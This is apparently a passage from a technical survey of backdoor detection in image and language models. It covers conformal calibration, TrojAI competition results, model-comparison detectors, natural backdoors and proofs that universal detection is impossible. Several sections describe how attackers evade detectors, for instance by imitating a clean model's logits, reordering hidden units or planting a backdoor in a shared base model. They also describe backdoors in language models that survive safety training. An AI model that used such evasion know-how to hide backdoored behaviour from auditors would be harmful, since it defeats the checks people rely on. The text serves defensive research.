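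Suppose a model has four classes. If noise never changes its answers, each class receives a quarter of the labels and the LDP is 0.25. Now suppose the model has a backdoor that targets the fourth class, and noisy images from each of the other classes receive the target label 40% of the time. The fourth class's average share, and so the LDP, rises to (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4, or 0.55. According to CBD, this increase should occur when a trigger is small and still works on noisy images, because the region the model assigns to the target class is then close to every ordinary image.

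To find out which values are normal, the defender trains clean shadow models with the suspect's architecture. If there are N of them, the suspect's p-value is

q = 1 − (1 + number of shadow models with a lower LDP) / (N + 1)

CBD flags the model if q is at most 0.05. With 100 shadow models, the suspect's LDP must be higher than at least 95 of theirs. This method, called conformal prediction, uses only the ranking of the scores, so they don't have to follow a normal distribution.

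CBD gives two guarantees. The first concerns attacks. Let s be the LDP that a model has to exceed, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and π the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that the model assigns to the target class for any of the test images. CBD is certain to detect the backdoor if the trigger changes every test image by less than

σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The size of the change is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. If s is 0.4, π is 0.99 and σ is 1, for example, the limit is about 2.6. A trigger that works less reliably under noise, with π at 0.9, has to be smaller than about 1.5.

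The second guarantee is that the FPR should not exceed 5% as the number of shadow models grows. This holds only if, for any cut-off, a shadow model's LDP is at least as likely to exceed it as the LDP of a clean model that the defender might inspect, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Xiang and colleagues argue that this condition generally holds because the defender trains the shadow models on less data, which tends to raise their LDPs. Their measurements on four datasets support this, but in each case the shadow models and the inspected models had the same architecture.

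If the defender calibrates on clean models from invented pair A, the threshold is 1.82, since 95% of them score below that. Clean models from invented pair B average 3, so about 99% of them exceed the threshold, despite the supposed limit of 5%. The theorem does not apply here because its condition does not hold. Calibrating on pair B and inspecting pair A satisfies the condition and causes almost no false alarms, but it raises the threshold to 3.82, so the detector misses about 95% of the backdoored models.

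The guarantee can be weak even with the right architecture. Some shadow models have unusually high LDPs because they trained on little data, and these raise the threshold. Xiang and colleagues therefore let the defender treat the highest LDPs as outliers. Excluding the top 20% raised the TPR for a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 75%, but it also raised the FPR from 0 to 25%. The theoretical limit on the FPR also rises, to 24% for a large number of shadow models. The same adjustment caused no false alarms on traffic signs or on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos.

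Averaged over three attacks and three datasets, CBD with this adjustment detected 88.9% of the backdoored models. Neural Cleanse detected 67.8%, and its false positive rate was 20% on two of the datasets and 40% on SVHN. CBD could not guarantee detection of every attack it detected. For patches on traffic-sign models, it detected 90% but could guarantee detection of only 15%, because the patches change the image too much. CBD also can't detect WaNet, whose warping trigger stops working when an image is noisy.

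Clean models of a single type vary widely in LDP. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean SVHN models with the same architecture, training settings and number of images per class. Their LDPs averaged 0.445, with a standard deviation of 0.125. The models may also have trained on different images, so the random seed may not explain all the variation. Either way, a defender with only a few shadow models could set the threshold much too high or too low.

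### Detectors that fit one competition round

The TrojAI programme tested detectors in rounds, each with a new collection of models. Teams developed their detectors on training models and knew which ones were backdoored. The organizers then ran the detectors on separate models that the teams couldn't see.

To check whether detectors had become too specialized, the organizers tested those built for each of three rounds of image classifiers on the models from the other two rounds. Reese and colleagues report that the round 2 detectors from a Purdue and Rutgers team did well on that round, badly on round 3 (though slightly less so than others), and poorly on round 4. Another team did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. The Purdue and Rutgers team improved with experience, and some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

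Detectors also overfitted within a round, learning details of their training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In round 4, three submissions from the same team did very well on the training models but poorly on unseen ones. The next submission did worse on the training models but well enough on the unseen ones to meet the programme's target.

Teams could also improve their results without getting better at separating clean models from backdoored ones. Early rounds used cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty is 6.9 for giving a clean model a 99.9% probability of having a backdoor, but only 2.3 for giving it 90%. In round 12, one detector gave every model a probability of either 0 or 92%. It had the lowest (best) cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. Another submission from the same team had a better AUC, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy,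 0.244. In round 11, a team reduced its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUC barely changed. Reese and colleagues attribute the improvement to adjusted probabilities. Adjustments that suit one collection of models may not suit another.

When researchers fed the scores of each team's best detector into a set of decision trees, the combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of 11 rounds. But they trained the trees on models from the same round, knowing which ones were backdoored, and a defender in an open setting wouldn't have such labeled models.

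### Which properties of a model matter

The TrojAI organizers also examined which properties of a model affect a detector's accuracy. For each of the more successful detectors, they trained a decision tree to predict when the detector would be right, then measured how much each property contributed to the prediction.

Architecture mattered little in some rounds, shifting accuracy by an average of about half a percentage point in round 4. In round 11, the hardest architecture differed between two teams. One team's detectors were right about 95% of ResNet-50 models, 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNetV2 models. The other team's were right about 83% of ResNet-50 models, 76% of vision transformers and 84% of MobileNetV2 models.

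Other properties had larger or more consistent effects. In round 11, accuracy averaged 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more. In round 10, which used object detectors, it was 94% on models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% on those trained for longer. Setting a separate threshold for each architecture would not correct either difference.

These results don't contradict ArcGen's. The TrojAI teams had training models from the same round, so their results show how detectors vary across familiar architectures, not how they perform on new ones. In most rounds, the organizers also left out detectors with an AUC below 0.85, which probably removed some of the more sensitive ones. The data is also sparse, with about 300 usable models in round 4 for some 900 million possible combinations of properties. Some findings conflict, since less accurate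 models were harder to judge in round 4 but more accurate ones were harder in round 11.

### Larger models and other tasks

The TrojAI detector that learns from individual weights worked on several kinds of model when researchers retrained it for each. Its AUC was 0.99 on the image classifiers of round 11, 0.97 on question-answering language models, and 1.00 on one set of reinforcement learning models. On the object detectors of round 13, its AUC was only 0.52, while the best of the other detectors scored 0.93.

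Reese and colleagues say such methods are weak on large models because a backdoor's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant. An attacker also has more places to hide a backdoor in a large model, and a detector that examines more weights needs more example models to learn from. But size may not fully explain the result in round 13, and the task doesn't explain it either, since the same method had an AUC of 0.96 on the object detectors of round 10.

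Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. This seems too strong as a general claim, since BAIT did well on language models whose backdoors had a fixed target text. But Reese and colleagues are also concerned about triggers such as an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

Retraining a method for a new task is different from using a finished detector on it. The organizers could compare detectors across only three rounds, partly because each detector accepted only one type of model and task. They later tried to run old image detectors on newer image classifiers, but an update to PyTorch, the software that runs the models, prevented the detectors from loading them.

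### How few models most defences face

Most published defences were tested on a much narrower range of models and datasets than in these tests. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that most defences were tested on one to three types of model, and usually on three datasets. They count ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 as one type, although these are three architectures. ResNets were the most common models and CIFAR-10 the most common dataset. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet.

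Most of the papers also didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean model. For a detector, this means leaving out the false positive rate, the measure that differed most between BARBIE's own tests and the HTell benchmark.

Abad and colleagues ran their own experiments with four architectures and three datasets. They mainly tested methods that prevent or remove backdoors, so their results don't directly measure a detector's threshold, but they show a similar dependence on the model. One defence, Trap and Replace, reduced the attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 models trained on 100 classes of small photographs, but the rate stayed at about 51% on vision transformers trained on the same images. On ImageNet, several defences that had worked on smaller datasets destroyed the model's accuracy.

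They recommend testing on different model families and on both simple and complex datasets, rather than just increasing the number of models and datasets. The most informative version of this test for a detector would leave one family out of calibration, then report the TPR and FPR on that family at the threshold chosen from the others.

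## Comparing two models instead of judging one

Setting a detection threshold is hard without clean models of the same kind, which defenders often lack. Some researchers therefore compare the suspect model with a second model from a different source, even though the second may also have a backdoor. Two models that do the same job should mostly agree, so an input that makes them disagree sharply may contain a trigger.

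### Translating between two face models

Face recognition suits this approach because the models return feature vectors instead of classes. Unnervik and colleagues studied a backdoor that works for only one person, the impostor. When a photograph of the impostor contains the trigger, the model returns a vector close to that of another person, the victim. Without the trigger, the model recognizes both people correctly.

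Unnervik and colleagues call one model the reference and the other the probe. Before comparing them, they translate the probe's vector e into the reference model's space with a linear map:

e_trs = We + c

Here W is a table of weights and c is a list of constants. If the probe has N features and the reference has M, W has M rows and N columns. Earlier studies found that such maps work fairly well between networks trained for similar tasks, including face recognition.

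To find W and c, the defender runs the same photographs through both models and adjusts the map until the translated vectors point in nearly the same directions as the reference model's vectors. The photographs don't need labels, because the reference model's vector is the target for each one. About 13,000 photographs from a public collection were enough, and fitting the map took seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

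For each new photograph, the defender then measures the models' agreement as the cosine similarity between e_trs and the reference model's own vector. Cosine similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance used in ArcGen, so it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the two models output the same two features in opposite orders, so W swaps the two numbers and c is zero. For an ordinary photograph of the impostor, the probe returns (0.8, 0.6), which translates to (0.6, 0.8). The reference returns (0.6, 0.8), so the similarity is 1. When the photograph contains the trigger, the backdoored probe returns the victim's vector, (−0.6, 0.8), which translates to (0.8, −0.6). The clean reference still returns (0.6, 0.8), so the similarity drops to 0.

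The defender sets a separate threshold for each pair of models, for example so that 1% of ordinary photographs fall below it. This requires photographs but no shadow models, so calibration is much easier than for HTell or ArcGen.

### Which pairs miss more triggers

Unnervik and colleagues used two kinds of face model. They trained versions of FaceNet, a convolutional network, with and without backdoors on almost 500,000 photographs of more than 10,000 people. They also used a ready-made model from the InsightFace project as a clean model. It has a different architecture and was trained on about 42 million photographs.

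The large trigger was a checkerboard on the cheek, and the small one was a white square around a black pixel in the middle of the face. The small trigger was hard to plant. Its attack success rate averaged 39%, compared with 99% for the large one. Unnervik and colleagues kept a backdoored model only if it scored about 80% or more on all four measures: attack success, overall accuracy, accuracy on the impostor, and accuracy on the victim. This left 23 models with the large trigger and 6 with the small one.

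The table shows the percentage of triggered photographs that each pair missed. The three numbers in each cell are for thresholds that flag 0.1%, 1% and 5% of ordinary photographs.

| Reference model | Probe model | Same architecture and dataset | Large trigger | Small trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, clean | FaceNet, backdoored | Yes | 43.3 / 1.5 / 0 | 37.0 / 13.2 / 4.4 |
| FaceNet, backdoored | FaceNet, clean | Yes | 14.5 / 0.6 / 0 | 47.4 / 11.1 / 4.2 |
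| FaceNet, backdoored | FaceNet, backdoored | Yes | 76.5 / 31.2 / 2.0 | 42.9 / 12.2 / 3.6 |
| FaceNet, backdoored | InsightFace, clean | No | 75.6 / 36.6 / 1.9 | 80.0 / 33.2 / 4.9 |
| InsightFace, clean | FaceNet, backdoored | No | 91.3 / 49.3 / 12.8 | 77.2 / 32.4 / 6.6 |

At the 1% threshold, a clean FaceNet paired with a backdoored one missed an average of 7% of triggered photographs, while pairs that included InsightFace missed 38%. The architecture and the training dataset always changed together, so these tests can't show which of them matters more.

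A weaker fit between the two spaces would explain the difference. As an invented example, suppose the map between two FaceNets is accurate, and similarities for ordinary photographs average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If they follow a normal distribution, the 1% threshold is 0.83. Now suppose the map between FaceNet and InsightFace is rougher, and the similarities average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 1% threshold falls to 0.47. A triggered photograph with a similarity of 0.6 would be flagged in the FaceNet pair but not in the other. Unnervik and colleagues don't give this explanation, though they do say that the weaker model in a pair limits the method.

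Imperfect backdoors also cause misses. Some triggered photographs don't activate the backdoor, so the two models disagree little on them. In one model that Unnervik and colleagues examined, the trigger moved the impostor's vectors away from the victim's instead of towards them. They expect the method to work better against more effective backdoors, which produce vectors closer to the victim's, but they haven't tested this.

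The method still worked when both FaceNets were backdoored, with different impostors and victims. With the large trigger, however, it missed 31% of triggered photographs at the 1% threshold, compared with about 1% when one FaceNet was clean. Both models had presumably learned to react to the same checkerboard, which may have made the comparison less reliable. There was no such difference with the small trigger.

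At the 5% threshold, most pairs missed few triggers, but a border checkpoint that handles 10,000 travellers a day would have about 500 false alarms. The 0.1% threshold would reduce this to about 10, but some pairs would then miss more than 90% of triggered photographs. The trigger can also make two clean models disagree, because it covers part of the face. Clean pairs flagged 27% to 31% of photographs with the checkerboard at the 5% threshold, and 2% to 4% at the 1% threshold.

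An alarm provides two identities, one from each model, and a photograph that probably contains the trigger, but it doesn't show which model is backdoored. Unnervik and colleagues suggest that adding a third model could identify it.

### Searching for a trigger that divides two models

*Lie Detector* presents a method of the same name for customers who pay others to train their models. The customer gives the same task to two providers, then searches for a trigger that makes the resulting models process images differently.

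The method compares the models' activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). The defender sends n images through a model and records one layer's activations in a table A, with one row per image. Multiplying A by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) gives an n × n table of how similar each pair of images looks to the model. After centring this table, which removes the effect of the average activation, the defender has a table K for each model and computes

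CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(‖K₁‖²‖K₂‖²)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds the results. ‖K‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. It works for models with different numbers of features because both tables are n × n, and it doesn't change if one model's features are rotated or all multiplied by the same number.

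For example, suppose each model has a single feature. For pictures of a cat, a dog and a truck, one model gives 1, 1 and −2, and the other gives 2, 2 and −4. Both models give the cat and dog the same value and the truck a different one, so CKA is 1. If a trigger changes the second model's values to 1, −2 and 1, that model now groups the cat with the truck, and CKA drops to 0.25.

The defender searches for a trigger by optimizing a mask and a pattern on about 1,000 clean images, much as in Neural Cleanse. The search favours triggers that are small, push a model strongly towards one output and lower the CKA between the two models. The printed formula minimizes 1 − CKA, which would increase the similarity between the models. In the accompanying explanation this term is maximized, so the sign in the formula is probably a mistake.

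In the fourth block of layers of ResNet-18, the reported CKA was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones. In the first block, it was 0.974 and 0.945. The method therefore uses the fourth block, where the trigger has had more layers to change the features.

To rule out adversarial patterns that nobody planted, the defender trains both models a little further on 10% of the clean dataset and tests the recovered trigger again. If the trigger's success rate drops by more than 20 percentage points, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor, because further training on clean data should weaken a planted backdoor more than an accidental vulnerability. In tests on six architectures, this step reduced the false positive rate from 10–30% to 0% without missing more backdoors.

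Lie Detector detected 97.5% to 100% of backdoored ResNet-18 models, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. The tests used 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per attack. On LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, it detected 90% to 95%, with a false positive rate of at most 10%. The LLaVA tests used only 10 models of each kind, so one model changes a rate by 10 percentage points. Some of the published rates, such as 92.5%, can only be averages over repeated tests.

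The method requires both data and access to the model's internals. Under the threat model, the defender has no access to the training data, but the customer supplies the clean dataset and uses part of it for the tests. These two statements are compatible if the customer knows which data they sent but not which data the provider used. The defender also reads activations, computes gradients and retrains the models, none of which is possible through an ordinary online service.

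### Testing a provider by mystery shopping

A defender who can train models doesn't need a second supplier. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer, orders a model from a training service, and compares it with models the authority has trained on computers it trusts.

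They look for semantic backdoors, whose triggers are natural content instead of an added pattern. Triggers in earlier research include green cars and cars with racing stripes. In one of their own models, they labelled pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse" during training. Many detectors work by reconstructing an added patch, which semantic backdoors don't have.

The authority chooses the dataset and knows the training settings, so it can train reference models the same way the suspect model was trained. The main experiments used 14 clean and 14 backdoored reference models, each with a different random seed. To compare two models, the authority measures the cosine distance between their logits on each of a set of test images. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these cosine distances. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean reference models.

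The authority chooses the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The backdoored reference models help set the threshold, but their backdoors don't have to match the provider's.

Berta and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They held out each of the 28 models in turn and classified it using the others. With ordinary training, the method classified 26 of the 28 models correctly on both datasets, for a J of 0.86. J rose to 1 on both when the authority requested adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. K-Arm, which searches for small patches, scored at most 0.36. With only 28 models, even a perfect result is compatible with a true J as low as 0.80.

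The method was less reliable on some other datasets. On a 100-person face dataset with ordinary training, J was 0.50 with test images and 0.71 with training images. On a dog-breed dataset, it was 0.43 with test images and 0.29 with training images. An authority can choose the dataset and images that work best, but only after training enough models to compare them.

A provider that knows about the method can train a clean model first, then train a backdoored one to imitate its logits on ordinary images. Berta and colleagues counter this by using the suspect model to generate unusual images that it still confidently assigns to a class. For the model with the fruit backdoor, some of the images generated for "horse" looked like fruit. In a test with both ordinary and adaptive attacks, J was 0.72 with generated images and 0.48 with test images, even though the authority had 180 reference models.

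This method needs data, all of which the authority supplies. It needs only the model's logits when the test images are ordinary ones, but generating test images requires access to the model's internals. Training the reference models takes roughly 100 times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse them as long as the task stays secret.

A good result also applies only to the model the authority ordered. A provider could train that model honestly and plant backdoors in models for other customers. A bad result doesn't prove an attack, since a provider could also produce a model that differs from the references by training for less time than agreed to save money.

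### When two suppliers share a backdoor

Comparing two suppliers' models works only if the suppliers don't plant or inherit the same backdoor. Unnervik and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to use the same trigger, impostor and victim in both models, which is difficult when the models come from different places. If an attacker managed this, both models would return the victim's vector for a triggered photograph, and the translated vectors would match.

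PRISM failed in this way when Xu and colleagues planted the same backdoor in both of its models. Lie Detector might do somewhat better against a shared backdoor, because part of its search looks for a trigger that strongly affects a model's output, whatever the other model does. But its main experiments don't test this case.

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) have a client send the same short stretch of training to several cloud providers and treat the tightest group of similar models as honest. They explicitly assume that malicious providers neither cooperate nor use identical backdoors. Under these conditions, with half of the providers malicious, the method judged 239 of 240 correctly. If malicious providers cooperated, their models could form a tight group that the client might mistake for the honest one.

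Two suppliers can end up with the same backdoor without cooperating. If an attacker poisons a public dataset and both suppliers train on it, their models can learn the same trigger and target. Lie Detector gives both suppliers the same data, which makes the models easier to compare but also creates this risk. If the customer unknowingly collected poisoned images, two honest suppliers could return models with the same backdoor. Mystery shopping has the same weakness, because the authority uses one dataset for both the reference models and the order, and training on trusted computers doesn't remove poison from the data.

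Two suppliers can also inherit the same backdoor by adapting the same public base model. Suppose 1 in 50 models has a backdoor. If two suppliers work separately, only about 1 in 2,500 pairs will have a backdoor in both models, and the two backdoors will probably differ. If both suppliers adapt the same base model and any backdoor in it survives, 1 in 50 pairs will have the same backdoor in both models.

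In an experiment, Jia and colleagues gave some providers a partly trained model that already had a backdoor. The method correctly judged providers to be honest if they added nothing malicious when they continued the training. But it compares only the training that the providers did themselves, so a client could find no malicious provider and still receive a backdoored model.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) test several ways to compare a language model with the base model it was adapted from. One method subtracts the base model's weights from the adapted model's, finds the main directions of change and translates them into a ranked list of words. If the model was trained to mention whales after a trigger, a useful result has "whale" near the top of the list. Their best version put a word related to the backdoor among the first ten in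 11 of 12 tests.

A method that compares only the two models' output probabilities also ranked a whale word first. Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained another version with a penalty for giving whale words a noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. The highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd in the output comparison, while the weight comparison still ranked one first. An attacker can also evade the weight comparison by reordering the model's hidden units. In either case, a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

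The common origin makes these comparisons easier because most of the two models' weights are nearly the same, so the changes stand out. But Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the base model is clean. If it has a backdoor that the adapted model inherits unchanged, subtracting one model from the other removes the evidence. They also note that some language-model backdoors survive standard safety training, so adapting a model may not remove an inherited backdoor. Such a backdoor could also pass Lie Detector's fine-tuning test, which relies on further training to weaken backdoors.

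A defender can reduce the risk of a shared backdoor by choosing two models built from different base models and trained on different data. However, more independent models may be harder to compare. In the face-recognition tests, the pairs with different architectures and datasets were the least likely to share a backdoor by accident, but they missed the most triggered photographs.

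## Clean models that look backdoored, and the limits of detection

Comparing a suspect model with another can reveal a trigger, but a trigger doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Clean models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, and some of these models respond to a small pattern much as a backdoored model responds to a planted trigger. Researchers call these shortcuts natural backdoors.

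### Shortcuts that nobody planted

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models that other people had trained normally and published online, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made a VGG16 model trained on ImageNet assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. That patch was smaller than one an attacker had planted in another ImageNet model, which covered 4.6% of the image. In a film review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative.

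*Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports similar results for clean models that classify digits, traffic signs and faces. A single trigger recovered for each model had success rates of 81%, 74% and 90%, respectively.

Many of these shortcuts come from the training data. For example, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that adding antlers to a picture of another animal makes a CIFAR-10 model more likely to classify it as a deer. Shortcuts can also come from similarity between classes. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), any model that separates two similar kinds of bird may have a natural backdoor between them, since a small change is enough to turn one into the other.

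Language models have natural backdoors too. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models that process computer code, for example to find defects. They found that natural backdoors were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. The triggers are often ordinary names in the code that happen to occur with one label in the training data. These triggers worked less reliably than planted ones.

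Natural backdoors overlap with adversarial examples, some of which work on many images at once. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two by origin, since a natural trigger comes from a feature in the training data and an adversarial pattern need not resemble anything there. This distinction is clear for antlers but less so for the patch in the VGG16 model. A computer search produced that patch, and such a search can exploit a model's general sensitivity as well as a shortcut it has learned.

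### Clean models that fooled the TrojAI teams

The TrojAI organizers expected this problem. If a model keeps misclassifying one class, the cause may be a backdoor or poor training. They tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that planted triggers would stand out. Even so, Reese and colleagues call false positives "a major issue" throughout the programme. *EX-RAY* reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in round 2 had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

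Researchers took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. The table combines their counts from 12 rounds.

| Type of model | Rounds | Clean models | Flagged by at least half of the teams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 1–4, 11 | 518 | 27 | 5.2% |
| Object detectors | 10 | 72 | 8 | 11.1% |
| Language models | 5–9 | 1,080 | 89 | 8.2% |
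| Detectors of malicious PDF files | 12 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% |

These shared mistakes are not confirmed natural backdoors. In round 2, only 2 of 72 clean models met this standard, far below the 40% in *EX-RAY*. The two figures measure different things, and teams built filters to remove false alarms, so a clean model could have a natural backdoor without fooling most of the best detectors.

The researchers then checked whether the commonly flagged models shared other properties, such as architecture or number of classes. For each property, they compared the flagged models with 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round. In rounds 4 and 5, the flagged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training. This training was meant to make planted triggers stand out, but it may have made some clean models harder to judge. In round 5, half of the flagged models were trained on the same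 one of 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and testing many properties at a 95% threshold will produce some chance findings.

### Searching clean models for triggers

A separate experiment used the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11 to test whether clean models respond to patches as strongly as backdoored ones do. For each model, the researchers searched for a patch that would make it classify images of one randomly chosen class as another. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, and repeated each search from five random starting points.

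Large patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models. The planted triggers were small shapes on the sign, so small patches in that position were the fairest comparison. Some of these worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, but many of the successful ones activated the planted backdoor. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent images to the same target as that trigger. After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

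Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to distort the programme's scores. But Round 11 was unusually likely to support that conclusion, because only 1 of its 108 clean models was wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams, and its models had been trained to resist adversarial examples. Tao and colleagues' VGG16 patch had a success rate above 90%, so the gap between natural and planted triggers may be much smaller for ordinary models.

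The programme also looked for natural triggers that are not patches. Researchers trained a vision transformer on more than a million satellite images in about 60 classes, such as airports and hospitals. They tested whether its errors depended on the time of day, the month, the location or the cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate in images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times by about 14 times the variation expected from chance. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, but that search alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The difference doesn't show that the hour itself causes the errors, because images taken at that hour may also show different places. The researchers left for later work the question of whether models with such weaknesses cause more false alarms.

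The programme's experiment on large language models covered only planted backdoors. It measured attention, which determines how much each word influences the model's processing of later ones. The researchers compared a clean Gemma-2 model with two backdoored versions, one triggered by "thick" and the other by "seriously", using five prompts for each trigger. Each trigger received more attention in the model that had learned it than in the other two. They suggest a similar study of natural backdoors. If natural triggers also attract unusual attention, this measurement won't distinguish them from planted ones.

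### Has the detector made a mistake?

If a detector flags the VGG16 model because of its natural patch, a benchmark will count a false positive, since nobody planted a backdoor. But the detector is still right about the model's behaviour, because anyone who finds the patch can use it to control the model's answer.

Tao and colleagues say a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs, but one fixed way of changing inputs sends most of them to the wrong class while a person would still recognize the original class. This definition applies whether or not an attacker caused the flaw. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent. *EX-RAY* also treats intent as important. It argues that a model's creators should not be blamed for natural backdoors, which are inevitable, and that people can still use such models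 with care.

A company choosing a model to read road signs should care mainly about the model's behaviour. If a small sticker makes it read most stop signs as speed limits, the model is unsafe whoever is responsible. The same repair can also work for both planted and natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues used further training to remove the backdoors they studied, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. An auditor deciding whether to ban a supplier, however, has to consider intent, because a ban based on a natural backdoor would punish an honest developer.

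Behaviour alone doesn't give a useful yes-or-no answer, though. Tao and colleagues found a natural backdoor in all 56 models they searched, so a detector that flagged every one would have made no mistakes by their definition. A detector would be more useful if it reported how small the trigger is, how often it works and which classes it affects, so that a user could decide what to tolerate.

Some false alarms are mistakes by either standard. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that measures how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. It wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models, both trained with steps a quarter of the usual size. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoored model in the same test. The false alarms came from an unusual training setting, not from a shortcut that someone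 could exploit.

### Why missing data makes the two harder to tell apart

A defender who has the training set can look for the origin of a trigger. If antlers trigger the label "deer" and the pictures of deer usually include antlers, the shortcut has an innocent explanation. But if a yellow square appears only on stop signs labelled as speed limits, someone has probably poisoned the data.

Khaddaj and colleagues use the training set more systematically. They treat a trigger as one more feature of the data and measure its strength by how much a model's output changes when the training set contains one more example with that feature:

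s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature after training on k such examples. Their method assumes the planted trigger is the strongest feature and removes the training examples that contain it. If a natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, so they argue a defender has no reason to single out the planted one. In one experiment, they measured these strengths by training 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset, which someone with only a finished model cannot do.

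A defender with a few clean images can add a recovered trigger to them and check whether it looks like part of the target class, as antlers do, and whether it affects all classes or only similar ones. A data-free detector such as HTell only identifies a class that responds too strongly to noise. That response may come from a planted trigger, a natural shortcut or the class's resemblance to several others.

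Without access to a model's internals, a defender loses another clue for telling natural triggers from planted ones. Chen and colleagues found that a model's features for inputs with natural triggers are closely mixed with those for clean inputs, and are harder to separate from them than the features for inputs with planted triggers. To use this difference, a defender needs both the model's activations and examples to compare.

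Even the full training set may not be enough to tell whether someone planted a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The pictures were all plausible and correctly labeled, so a defender who found this shortcut couldn't tell from the data alone whether somebody had added the hats on purpose.

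### Detection as a coin toss

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a precise version of this claim in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*.

The setup begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, all N training samples come from the clean distribution P₀. On tails, an attacker makes each sample come from a different distribution, P_b, with probability γ. A sample can include both an image and its label. Standard training on these samples then produces a model. The detector receives the model and M extra clean samples, and has to infer the result of the toss.

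The detector's risk is its chance of being wrong, so guessing has a risk of 1/2. Pichler and colleagues call a detector "α-error" if its risk is at most α for every pair of P₀ and P_b that the rules allow, not just on average or against known attacks. They call such a detector universal because it assumes nothing about the attacker beyond those rules.

The rules must at least require P₀ and P_b to differ, since otherwise there is nothing to detect. Pichler and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same sample. They require a distance of at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001, the two distributions hardly overlap, which should make detection easier.

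They also consider defenders who know much more than the model:

| What the defender has | Is universal detection possible? |
|---|---|
| The model and some clean samples | No, if the number of possible samples is infinite |
| The training set and some clean samples | No, if the number of possible samples is infinite |
| The training set and the exact clean distribution | No, if the number of possible samples is infinite; yes, if it is small enough |
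| The training set and both distributions | Yes, if the distributions differ enough |

Pichler and colleagues prove their impossibility result for a defender who has the training set and knows the clean distribution. The result also applies to a defender who has only the model and some clean samples, because the first defender could train the model and generate the samples. It does not depend on M, the number of clean samples, so collecting more of them can't overcome it.

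### How much data a universal detector would need

If the number of possible samples is infinite, no universal detector of this kind can guarantee a risk below 1/2. If there are |X| possible samples, the training set must contain at least

N ≥ (log 2α)/2 + √((log 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α)))

samples, where log is the natural logarithm. For large |X|, this minimum grows with the square root of β|X|.

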